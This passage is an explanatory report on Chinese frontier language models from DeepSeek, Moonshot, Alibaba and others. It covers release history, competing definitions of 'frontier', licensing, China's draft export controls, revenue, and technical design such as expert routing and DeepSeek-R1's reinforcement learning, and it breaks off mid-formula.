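# Chinese frontier language models: who makes them, how they compare with American models, and what their values show

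## What counts as a Chinese frontier model

Chinese frontier language models are large language models that companies in China develop and that are nearly as capable as the best models anywhere. A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply; ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, runs on such models. Until late 2024, American companies made nearly all of the best models. Since then, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and several other Chinese developers have released models that rival the American ones on many tests, and anyone can download most of them. Users can now ask capable models from either country the same question about politics, morals or their own lives, which raises the questions of how much the models differ in ability and whether they also differ in what they treat as right, important or acceptable.

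### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units with connections of different strengths between them. These strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers gather a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet, and cut it into tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm compares this output with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people argue. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens of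 thousands of specialised chips or more, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If asked a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect which of two answers human raters preferred, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program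 runs. The raters and the company that writes their instructions therefore influence what the model will discuss and what it recommends. The choice of pretraining text also influences this, and an outsider who sees only the finished model will have trouble telling the two influences apart.

Automatic checks have been especially useful for training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The extra steps help most in mathematics, programming and science, but they use more computing power every time someone uses the model. Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on 6 November 2025. It produced 140 million tokens in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, about twice as many as OpenAI's GPT-5, the technology site Pandaily reported in *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally*. Developers can also make progress faster through distillation, which means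 training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation spreads existing abilities cheaply, but it cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

Kimi K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small routing component sends each token through only a few of the network's many blocks, called "experts". It has one trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for any one token. Running it takes roughly as much computation as running a model a thirtieth of its size, but all the parameters, about 594 gigabytes, still have to be held in memory. A parameter count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is the total or the active number.

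Moonshot published the 594 gigabytes of weights for Kimi K2 Thinking online, which makes it an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's machines, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Bengio and colleagues call a model open source only if its developer also releases the training code and data under permissive terms, which few do. Licences also vary. The research group Epoch AI lists DeepSeek's R1 as unrestricted and Kimi K2 Thinking as open with restrictions on use.

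Open weights make a model's values easier to study. A researcher can keep an exact copy and ask it the same questions years later, whereas a company can change a closed model without notice. The researcher can also test the model without the filters that a company may add to its own chatbot. But anyone can retrain the weights, for instance to remove refusals, and the developer cannot recall them, so many altered versions may end up sharing one name.

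Researchers mostly compare models' abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The scores are less reliable than they look. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model solved 71.3 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults for a model to repair. It solved 56.2 per cent when tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the standards agency NIST. Both figures may be correct, since the tools and instructions that testers give a model can change its score a lot. Models may also score well by remembering answers. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference repairs from memory, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from the American software company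 Cursor.

### Five ways to draw the line

"Frontier" has no agreed meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on rank, danger and computing power, as well as the view that the word is just hype. Britain's government and the companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul defined a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Taken literally, this covers only the world's leading model and its equals. An earlier, broader definition, quoted in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), includes models close to the average of the most capable ones.

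Other definitions limit how far a model can trail the best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it is at most twelve months behind the best existing performance across a wide range of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets a similar membership rule in *Our mission*. A developer must have a model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The Forum chose a wide definition to include companies beyond the current leaders. Brundage and colleagues concede that the number of models that qualify under a rule in months depends on the pace of progress. When progress slows, fewer new models beat last year's best, because it is nearly as good as this year's.

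A model can also be at the frontier of a smaller group. CAISI refers to a "domestic frontier", the best models from a country's own developers, and to an open-weight frontier, the best models that anyone can download.

Regulators have tended to classify models by how much computation went into training them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes this threshold as suitable only for a first filter. Epoch AI's documentation for its model database calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. Such cutoffs are easy to administer, and a company can tell in advance whether its model will meet them. But they measure ability only indirectly, and they have become less accurate as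 developers gain more from reinforcement learning and from having models reason longer when used.

### One model under every test

Whether Kimi K2 Thinking counts as a frontier model depends on which of these definitions is used. Most of the comparisons below use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 scores 150.

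| Test | Did Kimi K2 Thinking pass in November 2025? |
|---|---|
| Best in the world | No. It scored 145 on the index, five points below GPT-5 |
| Best in its country | Yes according to CAISI; on the index, level with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models |
| No more than a year behind | Yes. It stood eleven points above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Best that anyone can download | Yes according to CAISI; on the index, level with one Qwen3 model |
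| Ten largest by training computation | No. Epoch AI gives more than ten earlier models a higher estimate |

The first row would be the same for any Chinese model of the period because, according to Epoch AI, every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. The top score can also rise quickly. Twelve days after Kimi K2 Thinking appeared, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154 and nearly doubled Kimi's distance from the top.

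Other testers rated Kimi K2 Thinking higher. It scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, one point behind GPT-5 and ahead of every other model. Moonshot also announced that the model had set a record on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of several thousand expert-level questions, while using search and programming tools. A developer that can choose the benchmark can often find one on which its model leads. The review *Kimi K2 Thinking*, on the forum LessWrong, cautions against judging an open model by its single best result.

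CAISI, by contrast, concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking was behind leading American models on tasks that require many steps on a computer, such as repairing software or finding security holes. Those models included GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were three and six months older. Kimi K2 Thinking did better than Opus 4 on both mathematics benchmarks that CAISI ran and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but scored slightly lower on two broader tests of knowledge. It was therefore behind older American models in practical software work, but not in every area. This is roughly what one would expect if its developer had caught up on exam questions first.

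The model appears to fall short on the computing test, even though it came second in the world on one respected index. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than half the European threshold, which is meant to catch the most powerful systems. The estimate is uncertain, but the true figure would have to be more than twice as high for the model to qualify.

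For comparing countries, the most useful definition of a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest ability available when it was released, as long as whoever uses the term also states how near and by what measure. Counting only the best model in the world would exclude every Chinese model of 2025, and counting the best model in each country would include a country's top model however weak it was.

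### What makes a model Chinese

A model's country of origin is the country where its developer is based. Standard datasets use this rule. Epoch AI sorts models by the organisation's country, and Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch's figures, uses the location of the institutions where a model's authors work. The rule sometimes assigns a model to two countries, as with Google DeepMind's Gemini models, which Epoch lists under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

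Country of origin is much less useful for explaining a model's behavior than for labeling the model. A developer in China may train on different text and hire different people to judge answers than a developer in California, and it works under different laws and sells to different customers. If models from the two countries answer a question differently, we cannot determine from the label alone which of these differences is responsible. The label also does not imply that a model's answers represent the views of its country's people or government.

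For a study of values, a Chinese model still counts as Chinese when an American company hosts it. On 2 December 2025 Amazon's cloud division began to offer Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on its own service, alongside models from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese company MiniMax, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025). It added DeepSeek V3.2 and others in February 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon does not pass users' inputs or the models' outputs to the developers, so an American customer can use these models without sending anything to China. But hosting does not change the weights or whatever leanings they carry. The service would behave differently only if the host added filters or instructions.

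Cursor's Composer 2, a programming model from March 2026, is harder to place. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor started from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining on mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning on software tasks. Cursor did not name the Chinese base at launch. After an outsider spotted it in a model identifier, one of the founders called the omission a mistake, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi's weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor is an American company, but a Chinese company did the original pretraining. It is best to call Composer an American product on a Chinese base and to leave it out of any count that compares the values of the two countries' models. Cursor describes it as "frontier-level" at coding,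 but as a specialist model it would fail the general-purpose requirement in any case.

### Which evidence answers which question

The evidence on Chinese frontier models comes from people asking different questions, and readers often get confused by taking an answer to one question as an answer to another. Developers' technical reports describe as much of how a model was built as the company chose to disclose. Researchers who combine many benchmarks can estimate how many months separate Chinese and American models. Government institutes run their own tests to check developers' claims, and they also examine security and censorship. Blind votes between models' answers, download counts and records of paid use show which models people prefer and adopt, which may have little to do with which model is most capable. Investigators have also looked for traces of American models in Chinese ones to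 find out how much of the catching up came through distillation.

Studying a model's values requires separate methods. Some researchers give models social science questionnaires written for people to see which country's respondents they answer most like. Others ask models to write freely, take sides in a debate or advise someone with a practical problem, because a leaning that appears in multiple-choice answers may disappear in open-ended ones. Auditors of political content check which subjects a model refuses to discuss and when it repeats a state narrative, meaning a position that a government promotes.

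## The developers and their releases from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Nine companies made nearly all the Chinese models that came close to the frontier between December 2024 and December 2026. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax are start-ups that depend on investors, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and Xiaomi pay for their models out of much larger businesses. How a company earns its money partly explains whether it lets others download its best models.

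### The companies and their money

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for its early models, so DeepSeek had no outside shareholders to satisfy when it gave those models away. It has since started raising outside money. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), put the first round at about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion), with a second of the same size under way, and DeepSeek's valuation at $71 billion. According to widely circulated notes of a conversation with investors, Liang hoped to spend the money within half a year.

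Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in the same year, makes the Kimi models. It raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, according to Huxiu. A private funding round valued it at about $50 billion, and it hopes to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

Z.ai, known until 2025 as Zhipu, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University, and Epoch AI credits Z.ai's GLM models to both the company and the university. Much of Z.ai's revenue comes from Chinese government bodies and companies that run its models on their own machines, which gives it a reason to keep the models small enough for customers to afford to run. Z.ai and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, are both listed in Hong Kong. In August 2026, Z.ai had a market value of about $67 billion and MiniMax about $15 billion, according to Huxiu.

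The large companies have profits from other businesses. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, runs online shops and China's biggest cloud computing business. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot and the models behind it. Baidu, the search company, makes ERNIE. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, makes Hunyuan, and Xiaomi, which sells phones and electric cars, makes MiMo. Even these companies are feeling the expense. Huxiu reported that Alibaba and Tencent together put about 120 billion yuan into AI infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Alibaba also announced a sale of new shares to raise HK$80 billion, its first such sale since it listed in Hong Kong.

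### Thirteen months of releases

The table lists the main releases from December 2024 to December 2025. Most dates and access terms come from Epoch AI, and the parameter counts, in billions, come from the developers.

| Date | Model | Developer | Total | Active | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 | 37 | Open, with restrictions |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 | 37 | Open |
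| 22 Jan 2025 | Doubao 1.5 Pro | ByteDance | Not published | Not published | Closed |
| 29 Apr 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 235 | 22 | Open |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 671 | 37 | Open |
| 11 Jun 2025 | Doubao 1.6 | ByteDance | 230 | 23 | Closed |
| 16 Jun 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | 456 | 46 | Open |
| 30 Jun 2025 | ERNIE 4.5 (largest version) | Baidu | 424 | 47 | Open |
| 11 Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1,040 | 32 | Open, with restrictions |
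| 25 Jul 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba | 235 | 22 | Open |
| 28 Jul 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 355 | 32 | Open |
| 21 Aug 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 | 37 | Open |
| 24 Sep 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | About 1,000 | Not published | Closed |
| 30 Sep 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 355 | 32 | Open |
| 27 Oct 2025 | MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | 230 | 10 | Open |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1,040 | 32 | Open, with restrictions |
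| 13 Nov 2025 | ERNIE 5.0 (preview) | Baidu | 2,400 | Under 3 per cent of total | Closed |
| 1 Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 671 | 37 | Open |

All four closed models came from large companies. DeepSeek and the start-ups published the weights of every model in the table.

Several models in the table are further-trained versions of earlier ones. DeepSeek's five entries are all the same size because the company kept training the network it had built in 2024 instead of starting again. Kimi K2 Thinking is likewise Kimi K2 with further training. Agreement in values among the five DeepSeek releases is therefore weaker evidence about Chinese models in general than agreement among DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM would be.

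### Why R1 changed opinion abroad

DeepSeek-V3 attracted little attention outside the field when it appeared on 26 December 2024. R1, a reasoning model built on it, came out on 20 January 2025 and was front-page news within days. On 27 January, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company.

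R1 surprised people because it showed how short OpenAI's lead had been. In DeepSeek's tests of mathematics and programming, it performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI had shown o1 only in September 2024, and many people in the industry assumed that rivals would need a long time to work out how it was made, particularly in China, where American export controls restricted the supply of advanced chips. OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1's release, but the public could not use it until April.

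DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a paper describing its training, which OpenAI had not done for o1. The weights came under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. DeepSeek's chatbot displayed the model's full reasoning, whereas OpenAI showed users of o1 only a summary. Developers could also pay DeepSeek to run R1 for $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1. R1's openness and low price alarmed investors, who had valued American AI companies and their suppliers on the assumption that the best models would remain scarce and expensive. A low figure for V3's training cost added to the alarm, because many readers took it for the whole cost of R1.

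The market reaction was a poor measure of R1's quality. Nvidia's shares later recovered, but the change in expectations lasted longer. Chinese models have been gaining ground abroad ever since R1 because of their low prices and improving abilities, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. R1 also put pressure on Chinese competitors. Baidu's chief executive had long argued that closed models were better, but in February 2025 the company announced it would release the weights of ERNIE 4.5.

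### From GLM-5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In 2026 the releases came closer together and the models grew. Nearly every leading Chinese developer except DeepSeek released a new flagship in the weeks before the Chinese New Year on 17 February, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026). They hurried because they expected DeepSeek V4 at any moment and did not want it to overshadow them. Z.ai's GLM-5 had 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, about twice the total of GLM-4.6. Alibaba instead chose a smaller model, Qwen3.5-Plus, with 397 billion parameters, only 17 billion of them active. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the same size as K2 but was trained on images as well as text, and MiniMax's M2.5 was a smaller improvement on its previous model.

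DeepSeek released V4 in the spring. By June, DeepSeek and Z.ai were both moving into models with a trillion parameters or more, Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. In most months of 2026, the largest new open-weight model from China had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest American one had fewer than 130 billion, according to figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026).

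Kimi K3 was at the top of that range. Moonshot made it available through its own services on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in about a million tokens at once, enough for several long books, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The American news site Axios headlined its launch story *China just erased America's AI lead*. The headline went further than the article, which noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building stronger systems.

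Moonshot followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training and promises the weights by 4 November. The company released them by that date. TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) that about 104 billion parameters are active for each token. K3.1 Pro has four times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and almost three times as many active ones, so the storage the models need has grown faster than the computation needed to run them.

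Alibaba launched its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

### Why companies give their models away

In 2023, Chinese developers published weights mainly to become known. They wanted the goodwill of programmers, and few expected to compete abroad, according to Recode China AI. By early 2026 they were writing announcements in fluent English and comparing their models directly with GPT, Gemini and Claude.

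A foreign bank or ministry may refuse to send confidential documents to an unfamiliar company in China, but it can use that company's open-weight model without sending them. American hosting companies also distribute open-weight models and compete to offer each new one first. Other companies then build products on the models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 and the legal software company Harvey has done with Kimi K3, Huxiu reported. Some developers who try a model this way later pay its maker for access. Moonshot disclosed in early 2026 that its overseas revenue from such access had quadrupled since November.

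Alibaba has another reason to release open weights, because a company that builds on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). The Chinese government approves of open release. Xinhua, the state news agency, presents open weights as a gift to poorer countries and an answer to a Western "oligopoly". Official praise probably makes Chinese companies more comfortable releasing open weights, but they would have commercial reasons to do so without it.

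### Why some hold back

Anyone who can download a model can also sell access to it. A hosting company with cheaper electricity or better chips may undercut the developer, which paid for the training and receives nothing. Moonshot's licences show that it has become less willing to accept this. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition, as the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

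Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 keeps a display rule of this kind and adds a more expensive one. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. The K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes, more than two and a half times as much as those of K2 Thinking, so few private users can run the model at home. Many people who want to use K3 without going through Moonshot will need a hosting company, which Moonshot can now charge.

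K3's licence is stricter than those of most Chinese releases. More than 80 per cent of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters carry fairly permissive licences, according to Hugging Face figures that TMTPost reported.

Other companies don't publish the weights of their best models. ByteDance has withheld those of its main Doubao models from the start, and Baidu went back to doing so with ERNIE 5.0. Alibaba has moved back and forth. It kept Qwen3-Max closed, promised in July 2026 to publish the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, and then kept Qwen4-Max closed. These companies already have hundreds of millions of users or a large cloud business, so they need publicity less than a start-up does and have more to lose when a competitor hosts their model. That is the most likely explanation for the pattern in the table, though it does not explain why Alibaba keeps changing its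 policy.

Safety has also begun to affect the decision. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from parts of its training to avoid publishing weights that would extend what attackers can do. According to China Daily, the model scored 81 per cent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a version without the precaution. The Chinese authorities have considered firmer measures, and Reuters reported in July 2026 that they had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on overseas access to the most advanced models.

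### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The change would give the government a formal say in whether companies can export them. The ministry invited comments until 15 November.

The outright bans are narrow. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they would cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code, the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Exporting a longer list of technologies, including AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, would require a licence. Yicai Global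 reported in *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) that the draft also covers some core technologies of large language models. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain free to export.

For a model that does contain restricted technology, what matters is whether the technology itself leaves China. The ministry's spokesman explained how this would work in an interview with the Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

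| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Installs the model on servers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Installs it abroad on the company's own cloud | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Eligible for an automatic licence |
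| Has already published it, as open source or in a paper | Outside the controls |

The draft therefore does not apply to models whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3. Publishing a new open model that contains listed technology would count as an export, and the developer, which now needs no permission to publish, would first have to apply for a licence. The ministry says it would grant these licences almost automatically, but the government could later stop doing so.

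Until the final catalogue takes effect, any company exporting a listed technology must first register with the ministry and state the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. This applies to sales of ownership, licences for use abroad and transfers of control to foreigners. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes a social media account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on schedule less than three weeks after the announcement, so the interim rules have not stopped large open releases.

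### The revenue gap

The Chinese start-ups earn very little compared with the American companies they are trying to catch. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together had annualised revenue of slightly more than $2 billion in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than $100 billion, according to Huxiu. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than actual revenue over the past year. The Chinese figure also rests partly on market rumour, but even if the three companies earned three times as much, the two American ones would still earn about sixteen times as much as them.

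Revenue has grown fast from a low base. Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $100 million only in early March 2026, a month after Kimi K2.5 came out, CnTechPost reported in *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

Huxiu attributes the gap to weaker models, the difficulty of charging for models that others can download, and Chinese customers, who buy less AI and pay less for it. Most consumer chatbots in China are free. Alibaba's cloud business, which hosts other developers' models as well as its own, had annualised revenue of only about $7.3 billion from AI products. This suggests that the home market alone could not support three or four companies as ambitious as OpenAI.

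DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are together valued at about ninety times their annualised revenue, a higher multiple than either American company's, because investors expect their sales to grow. If sales disappoint, the start-ups will find it harder to raise money for their next, larger models and will have more reason to tighten their licences or stop publishing weights. Researchers who rely on open weights to study these models could then lose access to new ones.

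### Size is a poor guide to quality

Parameter counts grew from 671 billion to 2.8 trillion across these releases, but size is an unreliable measure of progress. In February 2026, GLM-5 ranked above Kimi K2.5 on Artificial Analysis's index with about 300 billion fewer parameters, according to Recode China AI. Kimi K3 scored 44 on that index, and K3.1 Pro, released three months later at the same size, scored 55.

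The release record establishes who published what, when and on which terms, but not how good the models are, because the test results in release notes are selective. Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro highlights a test of command-line work on which the model scored 65.7 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 per cent. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Moonshot's own figures put Kimi 30 points behind on a scientific version of the same test.

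## What the developers' technical reports show

Most of these developers publish a technical report on the design, training and test scores of each major model. The reports explain how companies with limited access to advanced chips came so close to the American leaders. They are most reliable on design, because anyone who downloads the weights can check it. They disclose little about training data, and their comparisons with rival models use tests the developer chose.

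### Routing tokens to experts

DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 are variations on one mixture-of-experts design, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek described its version in unusual detail.

Inside DeepSeek-V3, each token is a list of 7,168 numbers that passes through 61 layers. Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second processes each token separately and contains most of the parameters. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek split this second part into 257 small networks, the experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps:

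1. Each of the 256 experts has its own list of 7,168 numbers, which training adjusts. The router multiplies this list by the token's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The better the two lists match, the higher the sum.
2. A function called the sigmoid turns each sum into a score between 0 and 1.
3. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
4. It divides each of these scores by the total of all eight. The results, called gating values, add up to one.
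5. The eight experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its gating value. It then adds the shared expert's output and the token's original list.

In symbols, u is the token's list, e<sub>i</sub> is the list belonging to expert i, and E<sub>i</sub>(u) is that expert's output:

s<sub>i</sub> = sigmoid(u · e<sub>i</sub>)

g<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> / Σ s<sub>j</sub>

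new u = u + E<sub>shared</sub>(u) + Σ g<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(u)

Both sums run over the eight selected experts, so an expert that scores 0.8 counts twice as much as one that scores 0.4. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns these networks a subject and any specialisation develops during training.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually penalise imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, which the router adds to the score in step 3. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises that of each underloaded one by the same amount. Step 4 still uses the original scores, so the bias affects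 which experts process a token but not how much weight each expert's output gets. DeepSeek kept only a very weak penalty, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

Later models use a smaller share of their experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256, or 3.1 per cent, and Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, or 1.8 per cent, according to Moonshot's report *Kimi K3* (2026). DeepSeek has changed its own design only modestly. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it kept the bias method but replaced the sigmoid with a different scoring function and added experts to the first few layers, where a fixed rule assigns experts according to which token is being processed.

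### Saving memory and arithmetic

Each time a language model generates a new token, it uses every earlier token in the text. To avoid repeating work, the server stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, for every "head", one of the many attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. This key-value cache grows with the text and limits how many users a server can handle at once.

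DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads in each layer, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, so an ordinary cache would hold 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses these into 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct what each head needs, and stores another 64 that record the token's position. At two bytes per number, the 576 numbers in each of the model's 61 layers take up 70,272 bytes per token, or about 70 kilobytes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), compares this with 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest that DeepSeek-V3 accepts, its cache would take up about 9 gigabytes and Llama's about 66.

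To handle texts of a million tokens, Kimi K3 keeps a cache that grows with the text in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use a method called Kimi Delta Attention, which maintains a summary of fixed size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, gives these layer counts, which come from the configuration file that Moonshot published with the weights. K3's layers can also draw selectively on the results of earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Moonshot says that these changes, together with the smaller share of active experts and better training data, made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Outsiders cannot easily test that figure, because they would have to train several models with both K2's and K3's methods.

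DeepSeek also trained V3 using 8-bit numbers for most multiplications, instead of the commonly used 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory and in theory can be multiplied twice as fast, but they have only 256 possible values, so rounding errors are a serious risk. If all the numbers in a table share one scale, a single unusually large number can make the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale. The chips also added up 8-bit products imprecisely, with errors of almost 2 per cent in one test, so the software moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, prediction error during training stayed within 0.25 per cent of that of a 16-bit run.

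A last saving came from training V3 to predict two tokens at a time. Zhao and colleagues report that the second prediction is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which lets the model generate text 1.8 times as fast.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. The company skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate good answers, because it thought human examples might limit what the model could discover. *Nature* published a revised and expanded version of the paper in September 2025 that adds costs and details of the data.

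The training questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check the answers. For each question, the model wrote a group of 16 answers. An answer earned a reward of 1 if its final result was correct and 0 if not, plus a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the result in the right places. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each answer with the rest of its group. If r<sub>i</sub> is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

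A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

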